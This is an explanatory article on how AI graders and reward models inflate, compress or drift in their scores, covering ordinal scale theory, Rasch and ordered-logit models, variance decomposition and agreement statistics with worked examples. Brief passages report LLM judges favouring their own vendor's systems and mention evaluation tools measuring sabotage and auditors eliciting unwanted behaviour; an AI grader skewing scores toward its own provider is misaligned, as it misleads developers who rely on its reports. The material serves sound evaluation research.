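# Score inflation and scale compression in AI graders and reward models

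## Graders, their scores and the ways a score can go wrong

An AI grader is an AI system that scores the work of another AI system. Developers use graders because modern models produce too much text for people to read. Comparing two versions of a chatbot can take thousands of answers, and training one takes far more. Two faults are common in the scores. Score inflation means that a grader's scores are higher than a reference standard, usually the ratings of human experts, or that they rise while the work gets no better. Scale compression means that the scores vary less than the quality does, so strong and mediocre answers get nearly the same score. Human examiners' scores have both faults too, and much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from educational testing.

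### What goes in and what comes out

Most graders are either LLM judges or reward models. An LLM judge is a large language model given a prompt that contains grading instructions, the question, one or more answers and often a rubric. It typically writes a short explanation and then a number or a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main variants. In pointwise grading, the judge scores a single answer, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In both cases, the prompt can also include a reference solution, which helps most with mathematics.

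In pairwise grading, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, so 10 answers make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Pointwise grading avoids that, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss small differences, and that absolute scores probably fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped the order, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time.

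A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, with no explanation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction: a language model reads the prompt x and the answer y, and a small linear layer turns its internal state at the last token into a score r(x, y). The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which somebody has marked one as better. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

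P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A gap of 0 between two scores means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer wins, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the training loss. A reward of 3.2 therefore has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is a proxy fitted to comparisons, not an absolute measuring device. The model can even add a different constant to the scores for each prompt, called a *prompt offset*, without any penalty in training.

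The two kinds overlap. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish scalar graders, which return only a number, from generative ones, which write a critique from which a program extracts the number, and semi-scalar ones, which produce both. The type of grader affects resolution, meaning how well scores separate better work from worse. A scalar model usually returns the same number on every run, while a generative model writes a new critique each time. Liu and colleagues could therefore add up a generative model's whole-number scores from 1 to 10 over several runs and get a finer scale than any single run provides.

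### What people do with the scores

The most obvious use of a grader's scores is ranking, where only their order matters. A developer may rank whole models on a leaderboard, or have one model write several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n.

A pass mark asks more of them. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, presented an Anthropic tool that measures how often a model shows some unwanted behaviour, such as sabotage. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and the headline figure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. (A high score is bad news in this case, so an inflated judge makes the tested model look worse.)

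Tracking over time means comparing this month's scores with last month's, so the scale must stay the same. In training, an algorithm shifts the model being trained, called the *policy*, towards answers that score well. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a service, which the company is now phasing out, that lets developers give a grader a score range and a pass threshold and use it for evaluation or training. It advises developers to produce a smooth score rather than a pass/fail result, because gradual differences show the algorithm which changes help.

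### Scales, severity, compression and drift

The calculations that make sense for a score depend on its scale. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by the transformations that leave them intact. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, fixes only the order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also has equal steps, and only a change of unit or zero point leaves it intact. Ratings from 1 to 10 are ordinal unless someone shows otherwise, so comparisons of their averages can depend on the labels. For example, if system A scores 6 and 6 while system B scores 3 and 8, A leads by 6 to 5.5. Relabelling the 8 as a 10 preserves the order but puts B ahead by 6.5 to 6. Stevens accepted that such averages are often useful, but held that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.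 Statisticians have disputed his scheme ever since, and Velleman and Wilkinson argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that it does not reflect decades of progress in data analysis, but the warning about averages still largely holds.

*Severity* is a rater's systematic tendency to score work of equal quality lower than a reference does, and *leniency* is the opposite. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve LLM judges mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on its scale of 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on the same essays, yet all twelve correlated about equally with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation, so correlation with human marks, the usual check on a grader, cannot reveal severity.

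A small average offset can also hide large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judges with human experts on 302 answers. Four were lenient and one, GPT-5.4, was slightly severe. Grok 4.3 had the smallest offset of the four lenient judges, about 2%, but its scores differed from the experts' by 13 percentage points on average, more than any other judge's.

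Compressed scores cluster either near the top of the scale or in the middle. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports clustering near the top. Answers that GPT-4 preferred often scored above 8 out of 10, and the answers it had rejected scored only slightly lower. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs, and a smaller model, InternLM2.5 20B, did so in 16.9%. Clustering in the middle, with few scores at either end, is called *central tendency*. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines this pattern in clinical rating, where it is a patient safety concern.

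A regression slope can measure either shape. It is the number of points a grader's score rises, on average, for each one-point rise in the human score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports slopes from 0.29 to 0.44. Random error in the human labels also flattens the slope, so 1 is too high a standard. But a grader no noisier than a single human rater would have had a slope above 0.50 on the same data, so noise does not explain all of the flattening.

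*Drift* is a change over time in the scores given to the same work or to equally good work. A new version of the grader can cause it, and on a chart it looks the same as progress or decline in the model being tested. Evaluators tell the two apart by rescoring an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of examples that usually have human ratings.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, offer a compact model that puts these faults in one formula. They built it to study what happens when a newer judge replaces an older one, but it serves equally well for comparing a grader with a human standard. The score of an answer x is

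s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is a list of assessments of the answer, one for each criterion, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, w·z(x) is the weighted sum, and b is a constant added to it. The increasing function g converts the result to the printed scale.

A change in b moves the *origin*, which shifts every answer by the same amount before g applies and keeps their order. An order-preserving conversion of the old scores can undo the change. Such a conversion to a reference scale is called *calibration*.

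Changing the direction of w changes the order of the answers. For example, if answer P scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for polish, and answer Q scores 5 and 8, then P wins by 7.2 to 5.6 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but Q wins by 6.8 to 5.6 with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Zhang and Yang prove that, if the answers vary enough across the criteria, old scores can be converted to new ones without changing the order only when the new weights are a positive multiple of the old. This is because two answers with the same old score may deserve different new scores, and no function of the old score can return both, so someone has to grade the answers again.

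A nearly flat g destroys *resolution* because graders report whole numbers or close to it, and rounding gives answers of different quality the same score. Without rounding, a strictly increasing g would keep different values distinct. If every answer gets a 7, calibration can't recover the differences between them.

Zhang and Yang acknowledge that the model is a simplification. Nobody observes z, and a real grader may not combine criteria linearly. Scores alone also cannot completely separate b from g, because g may be any increasing curve and can absorb a shift. The letters are best read as names for patterns in the scores, not for parts of a network. Rating theory replaces g with a set of *thresholds*, the levels of quality at which a rater moves up a category. Random noise is a separate problem. Averaging repeated calls reduces it, but Sunkavalli found that this makes a judge's score more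 stable without making it more accurate.

### Five answers and three faulty graders

Suppose five answers to one prompt have true qualities of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale of 1 to 10, and three graders score them in that order.

| Grader | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Tied pairs (of 10) | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Inflated | 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
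| Compressed | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 6.6 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.77 |
| Reordering | 4, 2, 6, 5, 8 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Kendall's tau-b is a rank correlation. It counts the pairs that both lists put in the same order, subtracts those they put in opposite orders, and divides by the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs in the two lists. This gives 6/√(10 × 6), or 0.77, for the compressed grader and (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6, for the reordering one. Tau-b suits ordinal scores better than Spearman's coefficient, which is more common but assumes equal steps between ranks, as Stevens noted of rank-order correlation.

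The inflated grader adds 2 to every score, which raises the mean but leaves the standard deviation and ranking unchanged. The compressed grader behaves as if it added 5.6 to a fifth of the true quality and then rounded. Its standard deviation is a quarter of the true one, and four pairs tie. Its mean is also too high, which on its own would suggest simple leniency. The reordering grader might be rewarding polish that isn't part of the reference standard. Its mean and standard deviation are exactly right and a histogram of its scores would show nothing wrong, so the error is visible only when its ranking is compared with the true quality.

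With a pass mark of 6, two answers deserve to pass. The inflated grader passes four, but raising the mark to 8 fixes this. The compressed grader passes all five, and no other mark separates the answer of quality 5 from the one of quality 6. The reordering grader has the correct pass rate, but one of the two answers it passes should have failed. A high rank correlation is therefore weak evidence that a pass mark will select the right answers. Gupta and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.86 between the scores of Bloom's judge and human scores on 40 transcripts. Because their headline figure depends on a cutoff at 7, they also compared coarse bands of scores, and found the most consistent agreement in the lowest and highest bands.

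In best-of-n selection, the compressed grader does worst despite its higher tau-b. It ties three answers at the top, so it finds the best only one time in three. The inflated grader picks the best answer, and so does the reordering grader, whose mistakes are among the lower-ranked answers. Ties should therefore be checked as well as correlation. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports the same problem in a larger test. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 distinct values and tied 67% of the pairs. Its correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts drew good answers in general. Choosing by its scores captured 21% of the gain that perfect choice would have brought over random choice.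 On a separate set of matched pairs, asking the same model to compare two answers directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%. The model could thus distinguish many of the answers that it had tied when scoring them one at a time.

A constant offset doesn't interfere with tracking progress until scores reach the ceiling. The inflated grader already gives a 10 to work of quality 8, so its scores can't show any improvement beyond that, and the inflation compresses the top of the scale. The compressed grader's scores miss progress much earlier. A policy that improves from 5 to 8 gets a 7 throughout.

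The effect of a scoring error on training depends on how the algorithm uses the score. Common methods reward an answer for scoring above an average. If that average comes from other answers to the same prompt, a uniform offset cancels out. Tied answers give the policy no signal about which is better. The reordering grader does more harm because it scores the answer of quality 2 above the answer of quality 4, which pushes the policy towards the worse answer.

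## Measuring strictness and range use in ordinal ratings

People usually compare two graded systems by averaging their scores, but Stevens warned that the result can depend on how the scale is labelled. Suppose system A gets a 3 out of 5 for every answer, while half of system B's answers get a 2 and half get a 5. B has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. Changing the labels from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 2, 4, 4.5, 5 keeps their order but raises A's average to 4 and leaves B's at 3.5, so A now has the higher average.

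If one system has at least as large a share of answers at or above every point on the scale as another, no order-preserving relabelling can put it behind. In the example, 100% of A's answers score 3 or higher, compared with 50% of B's, but 50% of B's score 4 or higher, compared with none of A's. Neither system leads at every point, so which one comes out ahead depends on the labels.

The psychologists Liddell and Kruschke found that treating ordinal scores as metric, meaning equally spaced, can systematically invert estimated effects, so that the worse option appears better. More data doesn't help, because the error is in the statistical model, not the sample. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding and applies it to LLM judges.

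Evidence from surveys of people suggests that unequal steps between ratings usually distort results without reversing them. *Measuring the unmeasurable?* (2025), a study of wellbeing research, found experimentally that respondents' use of survey scales departs only mildly from equal steps. It then recomputed more than 30,000 published estimates from over 80 economics papers under such departures. The signs of the estimates mostly held, but their statistical significance and relative sizes became unreliable. These results give some support to averaging ratings. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a randomised experiment at the machine learning conference ICML, notes that its paper scores from 1 to 6 are ordinal but treats the steps as roughly equal. This is defensible for human reviewers, but may not be for an LLM judge that gives most answers the same two or three scores.

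### Latent quality and thresholds

Statistical models for ordinal data drop the assumption of equal steps. They give each answer a *latent* quality, a position on a continuous scale that nobody observes. The rater perceives it with some random error, and thresholds c₁ < c₂ < … divide the continuous scale into categories. Perceived quality below c₁ produces a score of 1, quality between c₁ and c₂ a score of 2, and so on. With normally distributed error, this is the ordered probit model. With logistic error it is the ordered logit, which has a convenient form:

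log [P(score > k) / P(score ≤ k)] = η − cₖ

Here η is the quality of the answer plus anything else that shifts its score. Fitting software estimates the thresholds from the data, so the distance between a 2 and a 3 can differ from the distance between a 4 and a 5.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) fits an ordered logit to LLM judges' scores. In its experiments, an auditor model tries to draw unwanted behaviour out of another model, sometimes with the help of a real codebase or a set of transcripts. A panel of judges scores each attempt from 1 to 10, and every distinct panel average becomes a category. An effect β multiplies the odds of exceeding any given score by e^β, so with β = 0.7 the odds of scoring above 2 and the odds of scoring above 8 both roughly double. The ordered logit therefore makes the strong assumption that an effect is the same across the whole scale, which would fail if,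 for example, the codebase made mild misbehaviour more common but left extreme cases as rare as before.

The model also shows how average scores can invert the order of two systems. A lenient judge on a scale of 1 to 5 might have thresholds at −3, −2, −1 and 0. Suppose the perceived quality of system A's answers has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while system B is better on average but less consistent, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all of A's answers score 4 or 5, for an average of 4.84. B's excellent answers can't score above 5, while its bad ones score 1, 2 or 3, so its average is 4.44. Grading more answers would not correct the order. An ordered probit that allows each system its own spread would, but it assumes that perceived quality follows a normal curve, which can be only partly tested using the scores.

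### The many-facet Rasch model

A score depends on the rater as well as the answer. The *many-facet Rasch model*, a standard tool for examinations with several markers, gives each influence its own term. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

where θ is the quality of the work, δ the difficulty of the item (a question or a line of the rubric), α the severity of the rater, and τₖ the threshold between categories k − 1 and k. All four are in *logits*, units of log-odds. The ordered logit compares everything above a point with everything below it, while the Rasch model compares two neighbouring categories.

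Suppose a scale has three categories, 1 to 3, with thresholds at −1 and +1, and raters score an answer of quality 1 on an item of difficulty 0. For a rater of severity 0, the log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1 − (−1) = 2, and the log-odds of a 3 over a 2 are 1 − 1 = 0. The categories therefore have relative weights of 1, e² and e², or 1, 7.39 and 7.39. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 6%, 47% and 47%, and an expected score of about 2.40. A rater of severity 1 lowers both log-odds by 1, which changes the weights to 1, 2.72 and 1 and the probabilities to 21%, 58% and 21%. The expected score for the same answer is then 2.00, about 0.4 points lower.

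Estimating raters' severity requires overlap in the work they grade. If one marker sees only class A and another only class B, a lenient marker looks the same as a good class. Examiners have to plan this overlap carefully when the markers are people, but LLM judges can all grade every answer, as they did in Sunkavalli's essay audit.

Katoch and colleagues combined this model for scores with a Bradley–Terry model for pairwise verdicts and fitted both to GPT-4's judgments on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn chat questions. The pairwise part has extra terms for answer order, answer length and the judge's affinity for models from its own provider. The fitted affinity was 0.41 logits, enough to turn even odds into a 60% chance of winning. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so without ties they ordered about one pair of models in ten differently. MT-Bench has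 no true ranking to check them against. The evidence that correction helps comes from simulations with 30 invented models, where the true order is known and the corrected method usually recovered it from fewer comparisons.

### Compression needs more than a severity term

A severity term moves all of a rater's log-odds by the same amount. In the middle of the scale, that shifts the scores without narrowing them much. To describe a rater who avoids the ends of the scale, the model needs thresholds specific to that rater, or a slope a that multiplies quality and so controls how strongly the rater responds to quality. The table below applies the three-category example to two answers with qualities −1 and +1.

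| Rater | Expected score, quality −1 | Expected score, quality +1 | Gap | Share on commonest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: severity 0, thresholds −1 and +1 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 0.81 | 47% |
| Severe: severity 1 | 1.29 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 47% |
| Very lenient: severity −3 | 2.71 | 2.95 | 0.24 | 84% |
| Middle-seeking: thresholds −3 and +3 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 0.20 | 87% |
| Weakly responsive: slope 0.25 | 1.89 | 2.11 | 0.21 | 57% |

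The last three raters separate the two answers by nearly the same small amount, for different reasons. The very lenient rater scores both answers near the top of the scale. Here severity does compress the scores, and harder questions or extra categories at the top would reduce the compression. The middle-seeking rater has a wide middle category and gives a 2 to almost everything. Its average score over the two answers is 2.00, the same as the reference rater's, so a model with only a severity term would not detect the problem. The weakly responsive rater still gives a 1 or a 3 in 43% of cases, so a histogram of its scores would look normal even though the scores depend little on quality.

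Rasch analysts object to adding such terms. Their central requirement is *invariance*, meaning that the instrument works the same way whoever uses it and whatever they rate. As Sachdeva and Boudol explain, a Rasch analyst treats poor fit as information about the raters or the items and doesn't change the model to accommodate it. If slopes differ between raters, the gap between two answers depends on who grades them, and no single ranking of raters by severity holds at all levels of quality. That is a good reason to keep the simple model as a standard and examine the misfit, but describing a compressed grader requires estimating the slopes and thresholds.

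The ICML experiment used a cruder method to adjust the scores that senior reviewers gave for the quality of reviews. It converted each person's ratings to z-scores by subtracting that person's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes differences in both severity and range use, but it assumes that everyone rated equally good and equally varied reviews.

### Nine language models on a human scale

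Sachdeva and Boudol tested these ideas on hate speech, where a Rasch-based scale already existed. The *Measuring Hate Speech* corpus contains 50,070 social media comments. Its 11,143 human annotators answered ten questions about each comment, from mild (is it disrespectful?) to extreme (does it call for killing a large group?). Here θ is the comment's hatefulness. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions. For the main comparison, Sachdeva and Boudol used 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each. They fixed comment scores and item difficulties at their human values and estimated only the models' severities and thresholds.

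All nine models were less severe than the median human rater. Because a high score means "more hateful", a less severe model here is one that flags comments more readily. Severity was −0.18 for GPT-5.4 and −0.76 for GPT-OSS 120B, so GPT-OSS's odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent categories were about 1.8 times as large. Across a wider set of 33 models, severity rose with a general index of capability (r = 0.52).

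A single severity value for each model hides how its severity varies between questions. Sachdeva and Boudol added an interaction term for each of the 90 combinations of model and question, and 30 of these were significant. They don't state the significance level for that count, but even at p < 0.1, the loosest level marked in their chart, chance would produce only about nine. A joint test of all 90 terms was also highly significant (χ² = 499.6 on 90 degrees of freedom). Every model was less severe than its overall value predicts on the summary question, which asks whether the comment is hate speech, and most were more severe on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both humans and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of humans and only 11% of models judged it genocidal. The models seem to have read the extreme questions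 more literally and the general one more broadly.

Most models also became more severe when the most extreme question came first. The shift was significant for the four least capable models, whose odds of choosing a higher category fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. Severity varied with the group a comment attacked, and the effect was significant for 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. For example, every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its general severity predicts.

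The thresholds bear most directly on range use. In a separate analysis of 5,990 comments, using a scale that Sachdeva and Boudol built from the models' answers alone, the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order. The Rasch model permits this because each τₖ concerns only two neighbouring categories, whereas an ordered logit requires its thresholds to be in order. Disorder means that some category is never the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness. In the three-category example, swapping the thresholds to +1 and −1 gives an answer of quality 0 a 16% chance of the middle score and a 42% chance of each extreme. The five options were therefore not working as five ordered steps. The usual fix is to merge categories, as the corpus's creators had done for human ratings, cutting the genocide question from five options to two. Part of the disorder may arise because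 few comments call for genocide and the middle options get little use.

It is unclear how far this applies to grading chatbot answers, because the models in the study rated people's writing. The study also covers only one subject, mostly in English, with one answer from each model per comment.

### Simpler statistics of range use

A Rasch model needs several raters and specialised software, but a simple table of how often a grader gives each score can show many of the same problems. For example, a grader on a scale of 1 to 10 might use only three of the ten scores, giving 70% of answers a 7, 20% an 8 and 10% a 6.

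The most common score has a share of 0.70. The chance that two randomly chosen answers tie is the sum of the squared shares, 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so the grader leaves more than half of all pairs unranked. *Entropy*, a measure of how evenly a grader spreads its scores, is −Σ p log₂ p, or 1.16 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives 2.2, the number of equally used scores that would have the same entropy, compared with the ten scores on the printed scale.

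Entropy ignores the distance between scores, so a grader that gives only 1s and 10s has the same entropy as one that gives only 7s and 8s in the same proportions. *Kurtosis* measures how much of the variation comes from rare extreme scores. It is about 1.8 for even use of ten scores, 3 for a normal curve and 3.3 for the grader above. A high value can indicate that most scores are tightly clustered and a few are far away, but kurtosis is a poor measure of narrowness, because a grader that gives half its answers a 7 and half an 8 has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible.

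None of these figures needs a reference standard, and that limits them all. If the answers really are alike, ties are correct. The regression slope against human scores does take quality into account, but it mixes two things, because

slope = correlation × (grader's standard deviation / humans' standard deviation)

A slope of 0.3 can come from a grader that correlates at 0.6 with human ratings and uses half the human range, or from one that correlates at 0.3 and uses the full range. The first resembles the middle-seeking rater in the table above, and the second resembles the weakly responsive one. A report of the slope should therefore include the correlation and both standard deviations.

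### Dividing the variance

When several graders score the same answers several times, an analyst can split the variance of the scores among its sources:

total variance = answers + graders + answers × graders + repeats

Scores vary for four reasons. Answers differ in quality, which is what the evaluation is meant to detect. Graders differ in severity. Graders also disagree about particular answers, which is an interaction between grader and answer. Finally, the same grader can give the same answer different scores on repeated calls.

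If judge 1 scores three answers 4, 6 and 8, and judge 2 scores them 6, 7 and 8, once each, the squared deviations from the overall mean of 6.5 add up to 11.5. Of these, 9 come from differences between the answers, 1.5 from judge 2's higher average and 1 from the interaction. Both judges rank the answers in the same order, so the whole interaction comes from judge 2 using half of judge 1's range. In real data, disagreement about order also adds to the interaction, so a large interaction is a reason to look for compression but doesn't prove it.

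Generalisability theory, the branch of testing theory behind this division, has two reliability coefficients. The coefficient for ranking counts only the interaction and the noise as error, while Φ, the coefficient for absolute decisions such as pass marks, also counts severity. For the six scores above, the usual estimated variances are 2 for answers, 0.33 for judges and 0.5 for the interaction. A single judge therefore has a reliability of 2/2.5 = 0.80 for ranking but 2/2.83 = 0.71 for a pass mark.

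*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that running the same prompt again captures only the randomness of text generation. In one of its pilots, a judge scored 20 responses twice and returned identical scores both times. A reworded instruction might still have changed every score, so the identical scores don't show that the judge is reliable. To measure the effect of wording, an evaluator has to paraphrase the scoring instruction while keeping the responses and checklist fixed, and even three phrasings give only an imprecise estimate.

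### What correlation and weighted kappa miss

Most validation studies report one number for agreement between a grader and human raters. A correlation doesn't measure severity, and it doesn't detect compression that preserves the order of the scores. It can also miss the opposite problem, where a grader uses a wider range than the human rater. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a human on 20 pairs of raw and AI-refined decompiled code, which is source code that software reconstructs from a finished program. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, and both preferred the refined version in at least 18 pairs, but the judge reported an improvement 2.8 times as large, almost entirely because it rated the raw code lower. With one human rater and no independent standard, the study can't show whose ratings were wrong, but it does show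 that the measured size of the improvement depends on the rater.

*Weighted kappa* is stricter. It compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that chance would produce, and in its usual quadratic form it penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance. It then equals

κ = 2 × covariance / (variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)²)

Both severity and compression lower this figure, but it doesn't reveal which one did. Consider three graders. The first reproduces the human scores except that it adds 0.71 standard deviations to each. The second keeps the human mean and order exactly but uses half the range. The third has the right mean and spread and correlates with the humans at 0.80. All three have a kappa of 0.80. The first needs a subtraction and the second a stretch, while the third has made errors of order that no rescaling will repair. (The squared distances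 also treat the steps as equal, so kappa changes under relabelling.)

In Sachdeva and Boudol's data, such figures can look reassuring even for a question whose thresholds were out of order, such as the one on violence. On that question, Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement coefficient, was 0.76 among the models and 0.70 among humans. The models' mean weighted kappa with the median human answer was 0.87.

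### What scores alone can settle

Without a reference standard, a grader's faults are hard to tell apart from the quality of the work, however much data there is. Ordinal scores make this harder. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026), a theoretical paper about judges whose errors resemble those of the reference, shows that thresholds absorb the location and scale of latent quality. For example, doubling every quality, every threshold and the noise leaves the scores unchanged. Three or more finely graded references help, but adding more ordinal ones doesn't, because each has its own unknown scale.

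Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that whether a judge's scores alone are enough to rank systems correctly depends on the number of score levels. They assume that the judge makes the same kinds of error for every system and is less likely to give better work the lowest score. With two levels, pass and fail, the ranking is then recoverable, though the true pass rates remain unknown. Good answers pass more often than bad ones, so a system with more good answers gets more passes, whatever the exact error rates.

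With three or more levels, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a judge gives system A's 100 answers 20 ones, 60 twos and 20 threes, and system B's 100 answers 35 ones, 30 twos and 35 threes. Suppose the judge is always right about poor (1) and good (3) answers but misjudges a quarter of the middling (2) ones. If it raises those to a 3, A actually has 20 poor and 80 middling answers, and B has 35 poor, 40 middling and 25 good. B is better, with a true average of 1.9 against A's 1.8. If it lowers them to a 1, A has 80 middling and 20 good answers, and B has 25 poor, 40 middling and 35 good. A is then better, with a true average of 2.2 against B's 2.1. The same scores are therefore possible whichever system is better. This is the relabelling problem again, because not knowing the judge's errors amounts to not knowing what each of its scores is worth.

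The theorem shows that such systems exist, but it doesn't make every ranking doubtful. Vossler and colleagues note that when score distributions differ greatly, the order may hold under any plausible pattern of errors. For closer cases, they use Bayesian inference, stating their assumptions about the judge and varying them to see whether the ranking changes. Merging a finer scale into pass and fail afterwards doesn't help either. If "pass" covers both adequate and excellent answers, a judge that wrongly fails adequate answers more often than excellent ones will have a higher error rate for the system with more adequate answers, so the assumption of equal errors no longer holds.

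The assumption can also fail with two levels, most obviously when a model grades itself. Vossler and colleagues handle that case by dropping self-grades, which requires at least two judges and four systems.

The rating scale has to be anchored to some outside fact. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) used benchmark answers known to be right or wrong to define the two ends of the scale, after first checking whether the judges could tell right answers from wrong ones. Without seeing the solution, the judges rated correct answers at 3.91 out of 5 and incorrect ones at 2.32. The researchers therefore set the scale using ratings made with the solution in view. Their statistical model would have run without problems either way, and they warn that this is no evidence that the scale measures quality.

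### Regression to the mean

Even a good grader can appear to compress the scale when compared with human scores. Suppose true quality averages 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and a human and a grader each score it with independent random error of standard deviation 1. They are equally strict and use the same range. The answers that the human scored 9 have an average true quality of only 8.4, because chance raised some of their scores and just 80% of the variance in the human's scores (4 out of 4 + 1) comes from true quality. The grader's errors are independent of the human's, so it gives these answers 8.4 on average. It gives the answers that the human scored 3 an average of 3.6. On a chart, the grader seems harsh on the best work and generous to the worst, which is the typical pattern of central tendency.

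Sorting by the grader's scores shows that the compression is an illusion, since the human's scores average 8.4 on the answers the grader scored 9. The regression slope is 0.8 in both directions. If the grader had really halved its range, the slope of its scores on the human's would be 0.4, and the slope of the human's scores on the grader's would be 1.6. As long as the errors are independent, noise can't push that second slope above 1, so a value above 1 is good evidence of real compression. If a second human has also rated the answers, the evaluator can instead sort them by the first human's scores and compare the grader's scores with the second human's, which regress toward the mean in the same way.

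The same effect can make a model seem to have improved when it hasn't. A developer who picks the 50 worst-scoring answers, changes the model and scores its new attempts will usually see an improvement, because some of the 50 scored badly by chance. Scoring the old answers again shows how much of the gain is due to chance.

### Interactions made by the end of the scale

Many experiments on graders compare two differences, for example to test whether a new prompt helps weak systems more than strong ones, or whether a judge favours models related to it. The standard calculation, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. On a scale with a ceiling, it can show an effect that does not exist. Suppose two systems each improve by 1 point of latent quality, one from 3.0 and the other from 4.5, on a scale that stops at 5. The first system's score rises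 by 1 point, but the second's rises by only 0.5 because it cannot exceed 5. The weaker system then appears to have gained half a point more, and a larger sample would only make this false result more statistically significant.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) demonstrates the problem by simulating effects that add up, then rounding the results to whole answers and clipping them to the range of the scale. In 19 of 20 settings, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time found interactions significantly more often than that. These interactions exist on the printed scale, so strictly speaking the test was working, but they are absent from the underlying quantities that researchers usually want to describe.

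A judge that rarely gives the lowest score can also shrink measured effects. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as friends or partners, ran its planned analysis with two judges. They ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. But judge B rarely gave a 0 and averaged 1.21 on the control conversations, compared with 0.29 for judge A. Since every test subtracted the control score from the treatment score, the inflated control scores shrank or reversed the effects. Of 24 detailed comparisons, one was negative under judge A and eight were negative under judge B. *CoMPASS* therefore presents the ranking as its finding and the effect sizes as specific to judge A.

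Measurements of self-preference carry the same risk. *CompanionBench* (2026) subtracts the other judges' average score for a conversation from each judge's own score, then compares this surplus between systems from the judge's vendor and neutral systems. GPT-5.1's surplus was higher for OpenAI's systems by 0.17 in English and 0.26 in Chinese, even when its scores for GPT-5.1 itself were excluded. This comparison removes differences in quality only if all the judges use the scale in the same way. A judge without favourites might stretch the range, adding a fifth of a point for every point above 3. If the other judges give the neutral systems a 3 and the vendor's systems a 4, this judge gives them 3.0 and 4.2, and the calculation produces a self-preference of 0.2. GPT-5.1's preference may still be real, and comparing OpenAI's systems only with neutral systems of equal quality would help to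 decide. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), an apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers excluded two judges whose inflated scores barely distinguished good work from bad.

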